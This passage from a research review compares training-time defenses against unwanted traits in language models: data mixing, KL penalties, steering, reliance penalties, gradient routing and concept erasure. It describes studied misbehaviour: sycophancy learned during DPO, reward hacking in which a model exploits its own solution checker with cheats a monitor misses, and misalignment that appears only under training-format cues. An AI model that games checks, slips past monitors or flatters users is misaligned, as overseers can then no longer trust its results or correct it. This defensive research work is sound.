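Adding 5% random chat data worked for Kaczér and colleagues, but mixing failed for Azarbal and colleagues, even though both groups added roughly 300 examples. The difference in data probably explains part of this, because Azarbal and colleagues also got better results with a more varied set of safety examples. They also counted any answer scoring below 80 for alignment as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used the standard threshold of 30.

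Some defenses blocked harmless learning. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of arithmetic operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached at most 1%. They applied the penalty to the task data itself, where it penalizes whatever is new, while Azarbal and colleagues applied it only to alignment data. The penalty still slightly improved accuracy on questions in Faroese, so it doesn't block every unfamiliar task. Preventative steering did the most damage in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with steering at the strength used in the table lowered it to 38%.

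### Sycophancy that no single example teaches

Selecting or filtering data is harder when no individual example shows the trait. Fel and colleagues studied such a case in OLMo 3, an open language model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO. They measured sycophancy by objecting to the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and counting how often it gave in. A judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. A large Qwen model had written the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers. The large model is much more sycophantic, so OLMo may learn the general difference between the two models.

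Fel and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 125,000 of these pairs. They also ran DPO at lower learning rates, which showed how much sycophancy a developer could avoid just by training less. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping, which adjusts the training signal for each example, all gave about the same trade-off. Using a sycophancy probe to select and remove 30,000 pairs lowered sycophancy only slightly.

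A reliance penalty, Gradient × Input, did much better. It kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while the model gained nearly all the usual improvement on six benchmarks, and it also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Shuffle, the best penalty at the intermediate layer in the Waterbirds experiment, failed here, so success with one reliance penalty doesn't carry over to the others. Preventative steering gave intermediate results.

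The penalty's effect was concentrated in a few layers. Fel and colleagues copied five consecutive layers from the protected model into the ordinary DPO model. This achieved up to 76% of the protected model's reduction in sycophancy and changed average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

This comparison doesn't include activation erasure or gradient projection. GRASP seems poorly suited to the problem because, with 125,000 varied preference pairs, the strongest pairing in the trial run's weight changes could easily reflect something else the preferred answers have in common, such as their formatting.

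### Gradient routing and removable weights

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behavior, but mainly in weights that the developer later deletes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which applies masks during backpropagation to control which parts of the network each training example can change. Like gradient projection, it leaves the forward pass unchanged. Unlike projection, which removes the same component from every example's gradient, routing sends the gradients of different examples to different weights.

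Researchers testing gradient routing in language models added new neurons, routed labeled examples of the unwanted material to them during training, and then deleted them. In a test on children's stories, the material to remove was stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the topic than filtering out the labeled stories. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

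Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering to an effect they call absorption. The labeled examples build features in the new neurons, and these features then help predict unlabeled examples of the same kind, so the other weights learn less from them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Data Filtering* that unlabeled examples did mostly update the designated weights.

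To estimate how much of a trait absorption can remove, let a be the trait's strength in the permanent weights and b its strength in the removable ones. Both start at zero, and fitting the data requires a + b = 1. If each grows in proportion to the error 1 − a − b, but b grows r times as fast, then b = ra and training ends with a = 1/(1 + r). For r = 3, deleting the removable weights leaves a quarter of the trait. If a projection instead blocks one route to the trait but leaves another open, there are no removable weights to reduce the error, so a can grow to 1.

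*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to reward hacking. Its method, GRAFT, adds a permanent and a removable adapter to each layer of a frozen model. Answers that a monitor flags as hacks update only the removable adapter, while other answers update both. GRAFT also trains the permanent adapter alone on a separate coding task, because the finished model has to work without the removable one.

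One test of GRAFT trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where the model also returned the code that checked its solution. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one of them. Penalizing the reward for flagged answers stopped that cheat, but the model used another in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, it cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and its success rate on puzzles that didn't allow cheating rose from 60% to 79%. Training both adapters on every answer and then deleting one left cheating at about 22%, so GRAFT's low cheating rate depended on the routing.

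GRAFT can fail if the model starts cheating on everything, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from. Deleting the adapter can also remove useful skills. In a version where only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked about as well as GRAFT and needed no monitor during training.

A developer could also use projection to route part of a gradient instead of discarding it. The developer would send the part of the gradient G that lies in a persona subspace to a separate adapter, then delete the adapter after training. If the columns of Q span the subspace, the main weights receive G − QQᵀG and the adapter receives QQᵀG. Because the model still learns everything in the data, training does not push it to re-encode the trait. The developer can also track how fast the adapter grows and which data makes it grow.

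However, the two parts add up to G. With plain gradient descent, a fixed Q and an adapter as large as the original matrix, the combined model therefore has the same weights at every step as in unprotected training. Deleting the adapter gives the same result as fine-tuning normally and then projecting the subspace out of the total weight change. Any part of the trait that ordinary training puts outside the subspace remains. The method would do better only if the adapter learned the trait faster than the main weights, for example through larger updates.

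In an early experiment on a related idea, a steering vector was too imprecise to sort honest solutions from hacks. Using steering vectors to initialize two adapters worked better, and deleting one adapter removed about 63% of the hacking. Methods that used labeled examples removed nearly all of the hacking.

### A test procedure

A low rate of misbehavior after training can have many causes besides successful removal. Each of these tests exposes a different one.

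| Test | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Unprotected runs at lower learning rates | The defense only makes the model learn less |
| The same edit along random directions | The chosen direction doesn't matter |
| Comparison at equal task scores | The defense gives up the wanted skill |
| Training well past the planned end | The defense only delays the trait |
| New linear and nonlinear probes | The concept has moved or changed form |
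| Unrelated prompts, with and without cues from the training data | The trait has spread beyond the task, or appears only in certain contexts |
| Separate scores for refusals and coherence | The model misbehaves less because it refuses or writes nonsense |

Training unprotected models at different learning rates can cover the first and third tests with one set of runs. These runs trace a trade-off curve, as different loss weights do in multi-task learning, and a useful defense has to beat that curve. Measuring rare behaviors also requires large samples. In the medical experiment, a developer would need about 2,200 answers per model instead of 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between GRASP and training-time erasure.

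Removing a random direction can be too weak a control. In a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 0.02% of a gradient's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A stricter control is to remove an unrelated direction that accounts for about as much of the gradient as the concept direction does.

Longer training can make a model's answers worse even when its harmfulness score stays low. Fel and colleagues trained two models with a reward that penalized content a frozen copy of the original model measured as harmful. After 50 updates, harmfulness on a standard test had fallen from about 0.70 to 0.01. It was still 0.01 after 400 updates in one model and 1,000 in the other, but the answers had turned into long moral lectures or repeated refusals. The two models answered only 40% and 58% of a set of safe prompts.

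Refusals need their own score from the start, since even the best checkpoints from this method refused 14 to 20% of the safe prompts. Coherence also needs its own score, because the standard misalignment score doesn't count incoherent answers. In Kaczér and colleagues' security experiment, adding random chat data reduced misaligned answers from 26% to 1% but raised incoherent ones from 19% to 26%.

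The original probe can stop working while the concept is still easy to detect with a new one. When Fel and colleagues trained models directly against a harmfulness probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, but newly fitted linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. If a new linear probe also fails, a nonlinear one can show whether the concept is now encoded nonlinearly. Probing later layers is also useful because they can rebuild an erased concept.

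If a probe can still detect the concept after activation erasure, the concept has survived or returned. After gradient projection or a reliance penalty, a probe should detect the concept even if the method worked, so the developer can instead temporarily erase the direction the new probe finds and see whether the unwanted behavior changes.

Unrelated prompts are the usual test for emergent misalignment, but they can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%.

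Dubiński and colleagues saw similar failures when they trained on harmless chat after the insecure code and when they used inoculation prompting. After inoculation, even harmless instructions that resembled the training prompt could trigger the misbehavior. The researchers didn't test projection or erasure, and GRASP's misalignment scores come from general questions without such cues. A developer should therefore ask the model the same unrelated questions twice, once normally and once in the format or setting of the training data.

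### Matching the method to the problem

Selected chat data or a KL penalty on alignment data is the sensible first choice when good examples exist for the situations that matter. Both take little compute, need no concept direction and have done well in direct comparisons. Projection is worth the extra work when such examples are missing or when these defenses fail the tests with training cues.

When the trait is incidental to the task and nobody knows its direction, a trial fine-tune can supply one. GRASP is the better choice if the base model has legitimate uses for the concept, because it aims to block only new learning, but it needs a single pairing to dominate the trial run's weight changes. If the task doesn't need the concept, CAFT is a reasonable alternative, since several groups have found that erasure during training reduces misalignment. Someone has to interpret CAFT's candidate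 directions, but doing so makes it less likely that part of the task is removed by mistake.

If the direction is already known and the model needs the concept, a reliance penalty is better supported than gradient projection. The developer should update the direction during training and try more than one form of the penalty. A persona vector found by prompting is a poor choice for gradient projection on its own, given the failures in *Shifting the Gradient* and in Nadaf's experiments.

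When the training text consists mainly of examples of the trait, removing that text is the best solution. If the developer needs the text to teach some other skill, preventative steering and inoculation prompting can limit what the model picks up, though both also weaken other learning. Preventative steering is risky in reinforcement learning, given the fall in mathematics accuracy. Routing fits reinforcement learning better when a monitor can identify only some of the bad behavior.

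When the base model already has a trait, the better options are to erase the concept from activations during deployment, if the model doesn't need that concept, or to train the model further with preventative steering.
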